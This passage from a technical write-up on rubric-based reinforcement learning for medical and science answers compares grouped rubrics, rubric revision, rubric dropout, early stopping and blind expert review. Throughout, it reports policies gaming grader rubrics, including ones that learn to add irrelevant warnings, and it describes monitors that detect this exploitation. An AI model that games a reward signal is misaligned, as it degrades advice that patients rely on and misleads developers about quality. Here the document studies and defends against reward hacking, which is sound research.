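The main part of the same method, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls protocol-level rubrics, changes how criteria are combined. A model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical decision. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. This resembles Harvey's all-pass rule but applies to parts of an answer instead of the whole document.

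In the chest-pain example, answer A only tells the man to call an ambulance and scored 0.50, while answer B scored 0.55 despite a penalty of −5 for false reassurance. If the criteria for the ambulance and false reassurance form one group, worth 10 + 5 = 15 points, and those for the aspirin and the explanation form another, worth 6 + 4 = 10, the ranking reverses. Answer A satisfies the first group and scores 15/25, or 0.60, while answer B satisfies neither and scores 0.

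Answer A still wins if the penalty is −8, so the physicians who disagreed about that weight would now train the policy in the same direction. But they would still have to agree on the groups. If one of them moved the aspirin into the first group, both answers would score 0 and the policy would learn nothing from the pair.

| Medical training, Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
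| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping recovered more than a third of the lost appropriateness without reducing coverage. But giving the judge the whole list and asking for one score did just as well in medicine and needs no groups. Every trained model in the table still scored far below the untrained one on appropriateness. Points still add up across groups, and the policy trained with protocol-level rubrics wrote answers about three times as long as before training.

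Supervised fine-tuning on example answers produced the highest appropriateness in the study, 66.3. It also slightly beat protocol-level rubrics on HealthBench, 35.1 to 34.7, but it lowered the model's score on medical exam questions from 65.2 to 59.5. A developer who has good example answers should test this simpler method before trying to fix a reward.

### Revising or hiding parts of the rubric

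A policy trained against a fixed rubric can exploit the same weaknesses throughout training. In 2025, Rezaei and colleagues introduced a method that adds criteria as training proceeds. A model compares answers from the current policy with answers from a reference policy and turns the differences into new criteria. For example, if the current policy has started to add irrelevant warnings, the comparison can produce a criterion against them. The researchers reported improvements of up to 8% over fixed rubrics on several tests.

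Fan and Yoon also revise the wording and weights of criteria between stages of training. Without either kind of revision, Qwen3-4B's HealthBench-Hard score fell by 3.2 points, a larger drop than without the evidence checks. They accept a new wording only if it brings the judge into closer agreement with a panel of reference models and keeps the original meaning. This limits drift, but models make those decisions, so a physician should review at least a sample of them. By the end, the method had changed 45% of the physician-written HealthBench criteria.

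Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave the rubric unchanged but hide a random part of it at each training step. The grader scores all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns points only some of the time. The table gives scores from a stronger judge that wasn't used for training. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

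| Qwen3-8B | Medical, best | Medical, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About half of the criteria hidden | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout, which hides some of the criteria, slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Hiding 60% of the criteria made the medical score late in training slightly worse than using all of them. Hiding similar criteria as a group worked better than hiding each one independently, because a similar criterion that stays visible can keep rewarding the same trick.

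These averages also don't show whether dropout is a problem for medical rubrics. In the chest-pain case, an answer that never mentioned an ambulance would lose no points for it whenever the ambulance criterion was hidden. A developer could exempt such criteria from dropout, but the policy could then exploit any weakness in how the judge applies them.

### Stopping early

The dropout results also support stopping training sooner. With the full rubric, the medical policy peaked at 31.2, higher than the average late in training with dropout. The training judge's score kept rising after that peak, so the developer needs another signal to identify when the peak occurs.

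Scale AI proposes a way to decide when to stop training that doesn't require a stronger judge. At each check, the developer gives the policy the rubric, has it write answers, and measures how much less likely it would be to write those answers without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the policy learns to do what the rubric requires. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. In medical runs with the weak judge and three sizes of policy, stopping when the gap was smallest gave scores at most 0.13 percentage points below the panel's best, whereas going by the training judge's reward gave scores up to 1.81 points below it.

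The signal measures how well the policy satisfies the rubric, so it can't show that the rubric itself rewards worse answers. That damage may also come much earlier. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness under a weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and reached 23.8 by the end. Coverage rose over the same training, so a developer who stopped early enough to preserve appropriateness would lose much of that gain. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model had the same drawback, because it restored appropriateness only by preventing the policy from learning.

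Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that looks for exploitation in the training logs by comparing early and late answers. In the six runs where the policy exploited a planted bias, the agent's estimate of when this began was off by 20 steps on average and 82 at worst. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six. Each run had a single planted bias, though, and real judges have several at once.

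### Experts who didn't write the criteria

Physicians or lawyers who did not help write the rubric can compare answers from the trained and untrained models without knowing which is which. They shouldn't see the rubric or the scores. An expert who wrote the criteria may look for the points the rubric rewards, while a colleague who didn't is more likely to notice that an answer is too long or that its urgent advice is hard to find.

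This check can be quick if the problem is large. If experts preferred the untrained model 78% of the time, as Scale AI's panel did without rubrics, 30 comparisons would show a statistically significant preference about nine times in ten. At ten minutes each, those comparisons would take five hours. Reliably detecting a 57% preference, like the panel's on HealthBench conversations, would take more than 400 comparisons.

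Fresh experts may still prefer the same confident style as the people who wrote the rubric, and Wen and colleagues' results show the danger of rushing experts. They should have time to look up doses and read the cited cases, and some questions should have outcomes the developer already knows. The developer also needs to replace the experts periodically. If the same three physicians choose the best version of the model in every round, the developer will gradually select for whatever those three tend to overlook.
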